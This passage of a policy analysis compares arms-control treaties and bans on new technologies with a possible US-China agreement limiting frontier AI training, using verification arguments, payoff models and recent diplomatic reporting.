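The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has some of the strictest checks of any arms treaty. Its 193 parties may not develop, make, store or use chemical weapons, and must destroy any they have. They declare their stockpiles and past production sites to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which sends inspectors to confirm the declarations and watch the destruction.

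The OPCW also inspects the civilian chemical industry. The treaty lists chemicals by how dangerous they are and how widely they are used for ordinary purposes, and companies that handle large enough amounts must report them. A government that suspects another of cheating can ask for a "challenge inspection" almost anywhere at short notice. No government requested one in the treaty's first 25 years, perhaps because a mistaken accusation would be embarrassing.

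Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons and have destroyed all of it under supervision. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023, long after the original deadline of 2007. This is the clearest success in disarmament, but the treaty was only partly responsible. The two countries held most of the world's stocks and had already agreed in 1990 to stop production and make deep cuts. The treaty extended those cuts to complete destruction, applied them to other countries, and gave members a way to check that others complied.

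The Chemical Weapons Convention did not stop Syria from using chemical weapons after it joined in 2013. Syria joined after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people and the United States had threatened to bomb the country. It then gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals under OPCW supervision. But it had not declared everything, and investigators later found that its air force used sarin and chlorine in 2017. In 2021 the treaty's members suspended some of Syria's rights in the OPCW, which was a mild penalty for a government fighting for survival.

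The Security Council did little because Russia, Syria's ally, could block action. In 2017 a Russian veto ended a joint UN and OPCW investigation into who had carried out the attacks. The following year, OPCW members voted by a large majority to let the organisation identify attackers itself, a decision Russia could not veto. If an AI treaty let a majority order investigations, no single country could veto them either, although the United States and China might refuse to join on those terms.

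### How frontier AI compares

| Agreement | How parties checked compliance | Worst breach or exit | Effect of the agreement itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan (1946) | A UN agency would have run dangerous plants | Never adopted | None |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1970) | Declarations and international inspections | Iraq's secret programme; North Korea left and built a bomb | Probably restrained some countries |
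| US–Soviet and US–Russian limits (1972–2026) | Satellites, later also inspections | Both sides left or suspended treaties | Helped make cuts that both already wanted |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1975) | No inspections | Large secret Soviet programme | Little sign of restraint on the superpowers |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1997) | Declarations and international inspections | Syria hid and used weapons | Helped complete the destruction of declared stocks |

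*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that AI chips, like nuclear material, have civilian and military uses, require a lot of capital, come from a few suppliers and are easy to count. Biological weapons have no such bottleneck, because a laboratory can grow a dangerous germ from a tiny sample.

The compute needed for a given level of AI capability has fallen threefold a year, by one estimate, while the amount of uranium needed for a bomb has stayed roughly the same. For decades, the IAEA has treated about 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium as enough for one weapon. If that amount had fallen as fast as the compute, it would have dropped to about 100 grams after five years. A finished AI model is also easy to copy, which makes it more like a biological weapon than a nuclear one. An AI treaty would therefore have its best chance of working like the nuclear treaty in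 its early years, while dangerous training still needs a large site.

Frontier data centres are about as hard to hide as uranium plants, but it is harder to tell what they are being used for. They resemble vaccine factories, where the same equipment could make a medicine or a weapon. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that nuclear inspectors use physical measurements that trained experts can confirm independently, and that no comparable test can show in advance whether an AI system will cause harm. Inspectors could still measure chips and electricity, which favours treaties that limit hardware over treaties that limit capability. A ban on research would be closer to the biological convention, which has no inspectors, than to the nuclear or chemical treaties.

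AI has far more civilian uses than nuclear, biological or chemical technology. The chemical treaty could leave the huge chemical industry alone because its most dangerous products, such as nerve agents, have almost no peaceful market. With AI, the model that worries governments most may be the one that companies most want to sell. The nuclear treaty offers countries peaceful technology in return for restraint, and Plan A and the proposed consortium would offer access to AI in the same way. That would not satisfy a government that wanted to train its own frontier models.

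Countries may also find it harder to accept limits on military AI than on nuclear weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that once a country can retaliate after any attack, more nuclear weapons add little, so the superpowers could accept equal limits without much danger. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being useful.

Private companies build frontier AI, whereas governments owned the early nuclear programmes. The chemical weapons treaty is therefore the most encouraging precedent of these treaties, because private companies accepted inspectors. American chemical makers supported it, partly because they would have faced trade restrictions if their country had stayed out. However, the drug industry's fear of exposing its secrets helped to defeat inspections for biological weapons. AI companies are probably more like drug companies than chemical makers, because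 an inspector who learned their training methods could help a competitor. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) adds that UN bodies are often badly suited to working directly with private companies, and often oppose doing so.

AI differs most from all of these cases in how fast it is developing. Nuclear inspections began in earnest in the 1970s, failed in Iraq, and became stricter in the 1990s. Destroying chemical weapons took 26 years. Negotiators had time to correct their mistakes because the weapons changed slowly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a warning that similar institutions for AI might take "years or decades" to build, while Lifland and colleagues expect fully automated AI research in 2027. Governments could save some time by using existing inspection methods, but they would have to get much more of the design right on the first attempt.

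## How early bans on new technologies have fared, and which treaties work

A treaty on superintelligence would restrict something nobody has built. That has an advantage, because no army depends on it and nobody has a stockpile to destroy. But a government that signs early doesn't know how much it is giving up, and may change its mind when it finds out. Earlier agreements on new technologies have a mixed record:

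| Rule | Was the technology useful at the time? | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 declaration against bombing from balloons | Barely | It lapsed, and airships bombed cities in 1914 |
| 1899 declaration against gas shells | No | Armies used gas on a huge scale from 1915 |
| 1967 ban on nuclear weapons in orbit | Less useful than ordinary missiles | It has held so far |
| 1977 ban on hostile environmental modification | Slightly | It has held, but with little to restrain |
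| 1995 ban on blinding lasers | Yes, for limited purposes | It has held |
| Rules against cloning people | No | No confirmed births |
| Rules against heritable gene editing | Not when the first rules appeared | One known breach, in 2018 |

### Bombs from balloons and poison gas

At a peace conference in The Hague in 1899, governments agreed not to drop explosives from balloons or similar new inventions. The ban lasted only five years because an American delegate, Captain William Crozier, suggested that limit. Balloons of the time could not hit a target, so bombs dropped from them would have killed people at random. But Crozier thought later aircraft might be accurate enough to shorten wars, and he didn't want to give up that possibility.

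Governments renewed the ban on bombing from the air in 1907, but airships were improving by then, and Germany, France and Russia did not join. The ban also applied only to wars in which every country fighting had accepted it, so it restrained nobody in the First World War. German airships were bombing Belgian cities within weeks of the start of the war.

A second declaration in 1899 banned shells whose only purpose was to spread poisonous gas, before any army had a working one. The United States refused to join, partly because its naval delegate, Alfred Mahan, argued that nobody could yet know whether such a weapon would be unusually cruel or would decide wars. Germany joined, but in April 1915 its troops released chlorine from thousands of cylinders near Ypres, and German officials argued that the declaration covered only shells. Both sides were soon also firing gas shells, which the declaration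 plainly covered.

Governments let the ban on bombing lapse as aircraft improved, but broke the ban on gas while it was still in force. The gas ban's narrow wording gave Germany an excuse but probably didn't change the outcome. An AI treaty that capped only training compute would have a similar gap, because reasoning models can gain new abilities from extra computing power while running, without another training run (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*).

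### Weapons in orbit and control of the weather

The 1967 Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit, and nobody has found evidence of one there since. But neither superpower gave up much, because missiles on land and in submarines could already reach their targets faster and more accurately than orbital weapons could. The Soviet Union built a missile designed to enter orbit and drop its warhead before completing a full circuit, but the United States decided that this did not break the treaty.

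The ban on placing nuclear weapons in orbit may now face a harder test. In 2024, American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites. Russia denied it, but vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the ban. Such a weapon could disable large numbers of satellites with a single explosion in orbit, which a missile aimed at a city cannot do.

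The 1977 convention on environmental modification followed an American attempt to lengthen the rainy season over enemy supply routes in Vietnam. Aircraft flew about 2,600 cloud-seeding missions between 1967 and 1972, with doubtful results. The convention bans hostile changes to the environment that are widespread, long-lasting or severe. No government has formally accused another of breaking it, but it has been easier to keep because nobody has learned to steer a hurricane or set off an earthquake as a weapon. If superintelligence is possible, a treaty against it will have to prevent something that can be built.

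### Blinding lasers

The ban on blinding lasers is more encouraging because the weapon was nearly ready. In 1995 a Chinese company was advertising a laser that could damage soldiers' eyes from a few kilometres away, and the US Army was preparing to buy a portable one. That October, governments adopted a protocol against lasers designed to blind people permanently, and the United States cancelled its weapon at about the same time. Lasers have since become much cheaper and more powerful, but no army has made a practice of blinding people with them.

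The protocol banning blinding laser weapons has no inspectors. It has probably lasted because governments gave up very little. Armies have other ways to disable a soldier, and they fear having their own troops blinded. They can still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs, shoot down drones and dazzle people temporarily.

A ban on using AI to make biological weapons would be similar, since it would forbid one horrifying use of the technology and allow the rest, whereas a ban on superintelligence would forbid the general ability that makes AI valuable to an army.

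### Human cloning and gene editing

In 1997 scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. She was the only live lamb from 277 attempts. Many countries soon banned cloning people, and the Council of Europe adopted a binding ban in 1998.

Talks on a worldwide treaty against human cloning began at the United Nations in 2001. Almost every government opposed the birth of cloned babies, but some also wanted to ban the cloning of embryos for medical research. They could not agree, and in 2005 the General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration by 84 votes to 34. A treaty to halt superintelligence could fail for a similar reason. Governments might agree that superintelligence is dangerous but disagree about which useful research leading towards it should stop.

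No scientist has shown that a cloned person exists. National laws may have helped prevent human cloning, but the lack of demand has also helped. Cloning is dangerous for the child, and most people who want a baby have better options.

A 1997 Council of Europe convention banned genetic changes that a person's descendants would inherit, 15 years before the CRISPR technique made precise editing cheap. China never joined, but its own guidelines barred researchers from starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, did so anyway. He used forged ethics documents to recruit couples, and tried to make their embryos resistant to HIV by altering a gene called CCR5.

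The world learned of He Jiankui's embryo-editing experiment in November 2018, after twin girls had been born. A third child followed. Some foreign scientists had known of his plans and not reported him. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment. A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison, and China later made implanting edited embryos a crime. Nobody has announced another such birth since, although American start-ups have raised money to develop embryo editing.

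He Jiankui's gene-editing experiment suggests that professional norms and national laws can discourage most researchers, but that a small team with ordinary equipment can still break the rules without being caught in time. His experiment directly affected three children, so a late response could still prevent further cases. With superintelligence, the first breach might do so much harm that a late response would not help. A frontier training run is much harder to hide than an experiment in a fertility clinic, but forbidden research on better methods could, like He's project, need only a small team and ordinary equipment.

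### Autonomous weapons

Armies already want autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. Governments have discussed limits on these weapons for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which also produced the laser protocol. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), 128 countries have ratified the convention, and any one of them can block a decision.

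At a conference in Geneva in November 2026, Brazil and six other countries wanted to begin negotiating rules on AI weapons. About 100 countries supported binding limits, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, as The News International reports in *'Killer robots'* (2026). Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" (Løvold, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, 2026). On 21 November the conference agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, and left open whether it would be binding.

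Governments will start drafting rules on autonomous weapons, but even if they finish on time, the process will have taken 15 years. The Brazilian ambassador told a conference that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy". Activists say drones that strike targets independently have already appeared in a few conflicts.

Supporters could try to avoid the veto by negotiating elsewhere. Governments did this in 1997 to ban anti-personnel mines, and more than 160 countries joined, though not the United States, Russia or China. In 2025 five members that border Russia decided to leave because they wanted mines to defend against an invasion. An AI treaty made this way could put moral pressure on outsiders, but it would not cover the companies closest to superintelligence.

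### What 224 studies found

Individual cases can't show whether treaties generally work. In 2022 Steven Hoffman and colleagues published the first review of all the statistical studies they could find on the effects of treaties among three or more countries. They found 224 studies and combined the results of the 82 higher-quality ones.

The studies measured different things, from child labour to pollution, so the researchers converted each result to a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its margin of uncertainty. This puts the results on a common scale, but a treaty can score highly either because its effect is large or because the study had a lot of data.

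Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that only trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on security, the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises and the sea had no measurable effect overall. Outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only design feature linked to better results. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. Treaties negotiated among fewer countries also tended to do better, perhaps because each additional government weakens the text.

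These findings support an AI agreement that starts with a few countries and includes real penalties. But they don't prove that adding penalties to a weak treaty would make it work. Governments may accept penalties mainly when they already intend to comply, or when they care enough about a problem to act on it in other ways.

Inspections can still be useful despite the finding on transparency. In a treaty between rivals, each government can use inspectors' reports to decide when to respond, even if the treaty contains no formal penalty. The finding is also an average over human-rights and fishing agreements, so it is only a rough guide to a treaty between two nuclear powers.

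Results for some individual treaties call for caution. The United Nations convention on children's rights was linked to worse human-rights practices and more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest this may be because repressive governments win praise for signing and face few consequences for breaking their promises. But almost every country has joined the convention, so researchers have few non-members to compare with members.

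### States sign what they already mean to do

States tend to sign treaties that suit them. This makes the effect of the Non-Proliferation Treaty hard to measure, and it complicates studies of other treaties too.

It is hard to tell whether a treaty changes how states behave or mainly attracts states that would have complied anyway. In 2000 the political scientist Beth Simmons found that countries usually kept a promise to the International Monetary Fund not to restrict payments for foreign goods and services. Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that the countries that made the promise already differed from those that did not. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) defended the original finding, arguing that a treaty can both attract states that are ready to comply and hold them to their promise later.

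The early bans may have held because the treaties restrained states or because states had little need for the weapons. The ban on weapons in orbit mostly confirmed what the superpowers already preferred. The laser protocol may have done more, since two countries had weapons nearly ready when it was adopted, but even then the United States was giving up a weapon its generals could do without.

A state may want a weapon only as long as its rival might have it. Such a state would sign a ban willingly, and the treaty would still change its behaviour. Some critics therefore go too far when they think hostile governments never agree to limits that matter. NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, doubts that such governments would limit capabilities they consider critical to their goals. It also complains that Washington hesitates to accuse them of cheating because it wants to protect the negotiations,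 which is a fair warning about enforcement.

A useful test of an AI treaty is whether it changes what governments and companies would otherwise do. If the United States and China quickly agreed to ban something neither planned to build, the ban might create trust but would not slow a singularity. A limit that forced companies to cancel planned training runs would be much stronger evidence that a treaty was working.

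### Why inspections are hard to accept

Even when both sides would gain from a limit, they may have no safe way to verify compliance. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that an inspector who sees enough to catch cheating may also see enough to help win a war. An agreement needs a level of inspection that reassures one side without endangering the other, and often no such level exists.

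Their model shows how much inspection is needed. Suppose a secret project has a chance *p* of succeeding in a given period. If it doesn't succeed, inspectors have a chance *d* of catching it. The cheating state loses the benefits of the deal, *V*, if the project is caught or if it succeeds and so reveals itself. Success is worth *G* more than being caught and punished, and the attempt costs *c*. Ignoring the discount for later gains, the state has no reason to cheat if

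(*p* + (1 − *p*) × *d*) × *V* ≥ *p* × *G* − *c*

For example, let *V* be 1, *G* be 5 and *c* be 0.1. If the project has a 10% chance of success, inspectors need about a 33% chance of catching it. If the chance of success is 20%, they need about an 88% chance. Algorithmic progress would raise the detection rate an AI treaty needs, because a secret project could achieve more with the same hidden chips.

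In this model, a strong temptation to cheat doesn't by itself rule out a deal. If inspections revealed only whether a state was cheating, the two sides could always make them strict enough. This partly answers Aschenbrenner's objection to a safety treaty. But the model assumes that a state can respond to cheating as quickly under a treaty as without one, whereas a country that had halted its own AI projects would need time to restart them.

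Some historical evidence supports the theory. In the 1920s and 1930s, the great powers limited large warships without any inspectors, because spies could easily see a battleship during the years it took to build. The same powers failed to limit armies and air forces. Civilian aircraft factories could switch to making bombers, and Britain rejected inspections partly because inspectors would have seen how few weapons it had.

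Iraq had no active programme for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons after 1996, but it still obstructed inspectors. The inspectors wanted to search Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the office that had both hidden his weapons and handled his personal security. The CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams and was helping people who wanted to overthrow him. Coe and Vaynman conclude that he obstructed the inspectors because he feared for his life. American officials took the obstruction as proof that he was hiding weapons, and the 2003 invasion followed.

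The United States and the Soviet Union found a way to verify a ban on medium-range missiles in the 1980s while limiting what inspections revealed. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept them itself. The final treaty allowed narrower inspections, and a sensor at one Soviet factory could identify banned missiles without revealing the design of the others.

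### What inspectors would learn about AI

Some limits on AI would raise this problem more than others. Large data centres are somewhat like battleships, because satellites can see the buildings and their power supply. Inspectors would need access to count the chips inside, but they would mostly learn how much computing power a country has.

Limits on training runs are harder to check. According to Daley, inspectors might need to know how the chips are connected, how busy they are and what they are working on. They could then learn which sites do military work, how quickly the country could expand its computing power, and how a company organises its most valuable research. A ban on research would be worst, because inspectors looking for forbidden methods would have to study the methods themselves.

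Plan A would remove some of this danger by making AI research public, which would leave inspectors fewer secrets to steal. Military work in the same data centres would still be secret, so governments might have to move it to separate sites.

Better monitoring technology would help only up to a point. Daley warns that AI could infer secrets from harmless-looking records, such as the timing of a company's power use. A government that feared this would share less, its rival would become more suspicious, and sceptics at home would demand stricter checks. In 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year to enforce a ban on nuclear tests, while the Soviet Union offered three. Neither number came from a scientific calculation. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to check.

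Coe and Vaynman suggest three things that can make agreement easier: a neutral inspector, better ways to observe from outside, and more open societies. A neutral inspector would have to convince Washington and Beijing each that the other's spies had not infiltrated it, which is harder after Iraq's experience. Observation from outside works better for buildings than for software. The United States is much more open than China, so it would probably want more inspections than China would accept, as it did with the Soviet Union.

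### When military and civilian uses look alike

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, ask why inspections are acceptable for some technologies and not for others. They compare 24 kinds of weapons technology by how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses, and how widely armies and businesses use them. Their examples fall into four groups:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
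| **Military use is easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles from about 1970: limits agreed | Warships and aircraft: some limits, with few or restricted inspections |
| **Military use is hard to recognise** | Nuclear material: limits with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones and modern satellites: almost no limits |

When a technology's military and civilian uses look alike, inspectors have to examine it more closely. If the technology is also widespread, close inspection exposes many unrelated secrets. Nuclear plants are hard to judge from outside, but governments can let inspectors in without revealing much about their armies or the rest of their economy.

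Weapons in space became harder to ban as satellite technology developed. When the Outer Space Treaty opened for signature, satellites had few uses, and American officials believed they could recognise an orbiting weapon. By the late 1970s, armies and businesses depended on satellites, and a spacecraft that could repair one could also destroy one. The superpowers tried and failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban anti-satellite weapons. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to include the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans struggled to find a way to prove that it was harmless.

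Vaynman and Volpe place AI among the technologies that have almost no treaty limits. Military and commercial AI can run on the same chips with similar code, and AI is spreading through every industry. They expect governments to refuse to show rivals their algorithms.

This is a strong argument against a treaty on military AI in general, but a weaker one against a limit on frontier training, which needs rare equipment and huge sites. Daley places this training somewhere between missiles and biotechnology. Vaynman and Volpe also left parts such as microprocessors out of their data, so they did not directly test a limit on chips. However, they think most of the items they left out would fall in the same group as AI, and they know of no international agreements that limit those items. Their group of failures has only five technologies, which is too few to show that agreement is impossible.

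Governments can also make a technology easier to recognise. In 1964 American negotiators could not reliably tell Soviet space rockets from missiles, and talks on a freeze failed. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union kept its missiles in underground silos and launched larger space rockets from known sites, which helped make it possible to limit missiles without inspectors. Similarly, an AI treaty could require companies to train frontier models only at separate, registered sites. That would make honest projects easier to check, though inspectors would still need to look for hidden ones.

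Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states limit how they use AI where they cannot limit the technology itself. A government can detect an attack more easily than a hidden program, but only after the attack has caused damage. That delay might be acceptable for many military uses, but limits on use would not help if the first serious breach led to a permanent loss of control.

### The Montreal Protocol

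The 1987 Montreal Protocol shows how a treaty can make compliance profitable. Companies used CFCs in refrigerators and spray cans, but these chemicals destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. The treaty limited CFCs, and governments later agreed to phase them out completely. Governments have eliminated 98% of ozone-depleting substances, according to *Lessons for COP30*, an Earth.Org article that is otherwise critical of environmental treaties.

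The Montreal Protocol's trade rules made it costly to stay out. Members could not trade CFCs with non-members, and later could not import refrigerators or other products containing CFCs from them. A manufacturer gained little by moving production to a non-member, because it would lose its customers in member countries. As more countries joined, the market left to outsiders shrank, which gave the remaining countries a stronger reason to join.

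Substitutes made it cheaper to comply with the Montreal Protocol. The American company DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, was working on replacements and could expect to sell them once CFCs were illegal. Consumers did not care which gas their refrigerators used. Poorer countries had ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 a fund helped pay for their new equipment. China and India joined after richer governments agreed to create the fund.

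Violations could also be detected by measuring the atmosphere, without inspectors having to enter secret laboratories. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal production, and emissions fell again.

An AI treaty could copy the trade rules. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues already uses access to chips this way, an approach that would work best while a few countries make nearly all advanced chips and the machines that produce them. Cheap access to existing AI could serve the same purpose as the fund for countries without frontier AI companies.

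Substitutes are harder to find for superintelligence. A hospital that wants better diagnoses could use a specialised model, and a company could earn a great deal from the models it already has, but a government that wants the most powerful AI to keep ahead of a rival has nothing else to switch to. American officials in the 1980s calculated that cutting CFCs would benefit the United States even if other countries did nothing. A country that stops developing superintelligence alone may fall behind, so such a government's main reason to comply with a treaty would be confidence that its rival had stopped too.

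## Whether the United States and China would agree

Whether the United States and China would sign a limit and keep to it depends on what each could gain by cheating and how dangerous each believes a race to be. A government that would rather win the race won't stop just because it knows its rival has.

### When complying pays

Suppose two states have promised not to race towards superintelligence. These illustrative payoffs show how well a state does if nothing goes wrong:

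| | Its rival complies | Its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **The state complies** | 6 | 0 |
| **The state races** | 10 | 3 |

If either state races, there is also a chance *p* of a catastrophe, which is worth −20 to both. A state that cheats while its rival complies then has an expected payoff of 10 × (1 − *p*) − 20 × *p*, or 10 − 30*p*. That exceeds the 6 it would get from mutual compliance only if *p* is below about 13%.

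When *p* is below 13%, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both complied. Above 13%, mutual compliance is stable, because a state that trusts its rival to comply has no reason to cheat. Mutual racing is also stable, because a state whose rival is already racing faces the danger either way. It can expect −20*p* if it holds back and 3 − 23*p* if it joins in, so joining in is better for any *p* below 100%.

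A worried government therefore still needs assurance. The table shows how sure it must be that its rival will comply before complying becomes its own best choice:

| Chance of catastrophe | Value of cheating alone | Value to each if both race | Confidence needed in the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 0.7 | No amount is enough |
| 15% | 5.5 | −0.45 | 84% |
| 20% | 4 | −1.6 | 55% |
| 30% | 1 | −3.9 | 30% |

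The more a government fears a race, the less it needs to trust its rival to agree to a treaty. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the average risk estimates were above or below the 13% threshold depending on the question, so two governments could read the same evidence and fall on opposite sides of it. The less worried government would then decide the outcome. If Beijing put the risk at 20% but knew that Washington put it at 5%, Beijing would expect Washington to cheat and would race too.

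The threshold depends on how much a state gains by cheating alone. If that were worth 20 instead of 10, as it might be if Aschenbrenner is right that a short lead would be decisive, *p* would have to exceed 35% before a state preferred to comply. Inspections lower the threshold. If inspectors caught half of all cheating early enough for the rival to join the race, cheating would be worth 6.5 − 26.5*p* on average, and a state would prefer it to complying only if *p* were below about 2%.

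The example also assumes that two racing states are no more dangerous than one. If a second racer raised the risk from 20% to more than about 30%, a state would do better to hold back even while its rival raced.

### How a race creates its own danger

In the example, the risk of catastrophe is fixed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which the risk depends on how competitors behave. Several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each has some level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is its skill minus its safety, wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 30% chance of disaster.

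The teams also differ from ordinary competitors in how much they mind losing, or their enmity in the model. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Each team cuts its precautions until the better chance of winning no longer justifies the extra risk. If nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own, the chance of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*en*), where *n* is the number of teams, *e* is their enmity and *µ* is the range of skill. When *µ* is at least as large as *en*, the teams take full precautions. The table uses a *µ* of 1, which means that a team could make up for any lack of skill by dropping all its precautions:

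| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster if nobody knows any team's skill | Chance of disaster if everybody knows every team's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |

Hostility between teams matters a great deal in this model. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing it by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects, and they think agreements could then take teams out of the race altogether.

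The more surprising result is that a race becomes more dangerous when teams know each other's progress, because teams that know they are level cut their precautions to get ahead. This could be a problem for the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which would have the two governments exchange confidential information about their most important systems before they agree on limits. If the exchange showed that they were almost level, each might speed up. Once limits are in force, the same information would help each government confirm that the other was complying. The model leaves out this benefit because its teams have no agreement to keep.

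The model also supports part of the case for a lead. When everybody knows every team's skill, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A bigger lead therefore makes the leader more careful, unless the measures that widen it raise the enmity by at least the same proportion. If export controls doubled the American lead from 0.2 to 0.4 and also doubled the enmity from 0.5 to 1, the safety level would stay at 0.4.

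### Who gives up the lead

Even if both governments preferred a limit to a race, they would have to agree on where to set it. Suppose a treaty capped both countries at the level of the best American models. American companies would stop at once, while Chinese companies would continue until they reached the cap. If Finke's estimate of the gap is right, the American lead would be gone in about seven months. A ceiling that rises equally for both, as in Plan A, would also let China catch up. If each country instead froze its AI at its current level, the American lead would become permanent.

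Terms of the first kind are hard for Washington to accept. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, who leads the talks with China, said on 20 November that American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Beijing sees terms of the second kind as containment, and China's commerce ministry has already called Amodei's more modest plan a bid for hegemony.

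The United States could offer something in return for a limit that favours it. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, suggests loosening export controls on chips in exchange for a safety pact, according to Domino Theory's *How chip export controls might factor into the U.S.-China AI safety dialogue*. The article also quotes the consultant Paul Triolo, who thinks that publicly blaming China's progress on theft and loopholes "will make technical safety dialogue harder, not easier".

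So far the two governments have avoided discussing chip controls. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the controls were not part of the talks when Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in September. Leaving them out probably made it easier to agree on a way to communicate, but negotiators of a binding limit could hardly leave them out. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* lists chip controls among the issues the two sides need to settle, along with open-source models and China's access to American models.

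American chips may also be worth less to China than Mallaby assumes. Chinese companies can buy Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, under licence, but Bessent says they have ordered few because they are trying to build their own. He also thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind". If both statements are true, Beijing is accepting worse chips now to avoid depending on a supplier that Washington could cut off. It might still want a more advanced chip, but it would have reason to doubt that Washington would allow sales for as long as China was bound by the agreement.

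### The American position

The Trump administration objects to international control of AI on principle. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". A year later he accepted talks with China, but wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The United States has also asked the G20, a group of large economies, not to govern AI.

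Kratsios's objection is to a world authority, so it would rule out the international bodies in the draft treaties but not necessarily a bargain between two governments that inspect each other. Trump's own statements leave a little more room, though they have varied:

- On 14 September 2026, Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported.
- At the White House summit with Xi later that month, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).
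- In early November he told reporters that he didn't mind guardrails if they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters.
- On 19 November, in Shenzhen, he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports. The same day, by another account, he and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails".

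Trump has become more willing to mention safeguards, but he has consistently put the American lead first. He seems to see a large prize and a small risk, which in the payoff example would put the United States in the prisoner's dilemma. Reassuring him that China would comply would then not be enough. He would also have to become more worried about AI, or more convinced that inspectors would catch American cheating.

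Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence", or SI, because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. A document about SI from his administration may therefore not be about superintelligence in the usual sense.

### The Chinese position

China's government says much more in favour of international rules than the US government does. In October 2023 Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, which called for AI to remain under human control and supported UN talks on an international institution to govern it. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, with headquarters in Shanghai. China's proposals also oppose technological monopolies and promise developing countries better access to AI.

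These positions suit a country in second place, because global rules would restrain the leader and shared technology would help everyone behind it. They don't show that China would accept foreign inspectors in its data centres or stop its own companies at a fixed limit. China has refused to join nuclear arms-control talks with the United States and Russia while its arsenal is much smaller than theirs, and it might likewise refuse talks on AI while it is behind.

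China regulates AI services more strictly than the United States does. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow rules on content, and many must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The government could probably make its companies obey a treaty, but it has not used these rules to slow the development of the most advanced models. The rules do not cover models that a company develops but does not offer to the public, and they do not limit the computing power used in training. A safety framework that Chinese authorities published in September 2025 discusses loss of human control, but it is non-binding guidance for developers.

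Some Chinese scientists want firmer limits. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Andrew Yao, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, joined Hinton, Bengio and others in proposing several "red lines". One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. This would prohibit a fully automatic intelligence explosion, though people could still approve each step of a very fast one. Other experts, such as Xiao Qian at Tsinghua University, worry more about whom the rules would hold back. It is hard to tell how much either group influences Xi.

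The two governments agree more easily about misuse. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, points out that a model built in San Francisco or Shenzhen can be used for catastrophic harm anywhere. In May, it noted, American models had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and Chinese models would probably soon be able to do the same. This gives each government a reason to want the other's models kept from criminals, but little reason to give up its own.

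### From Geneva to the incident channel

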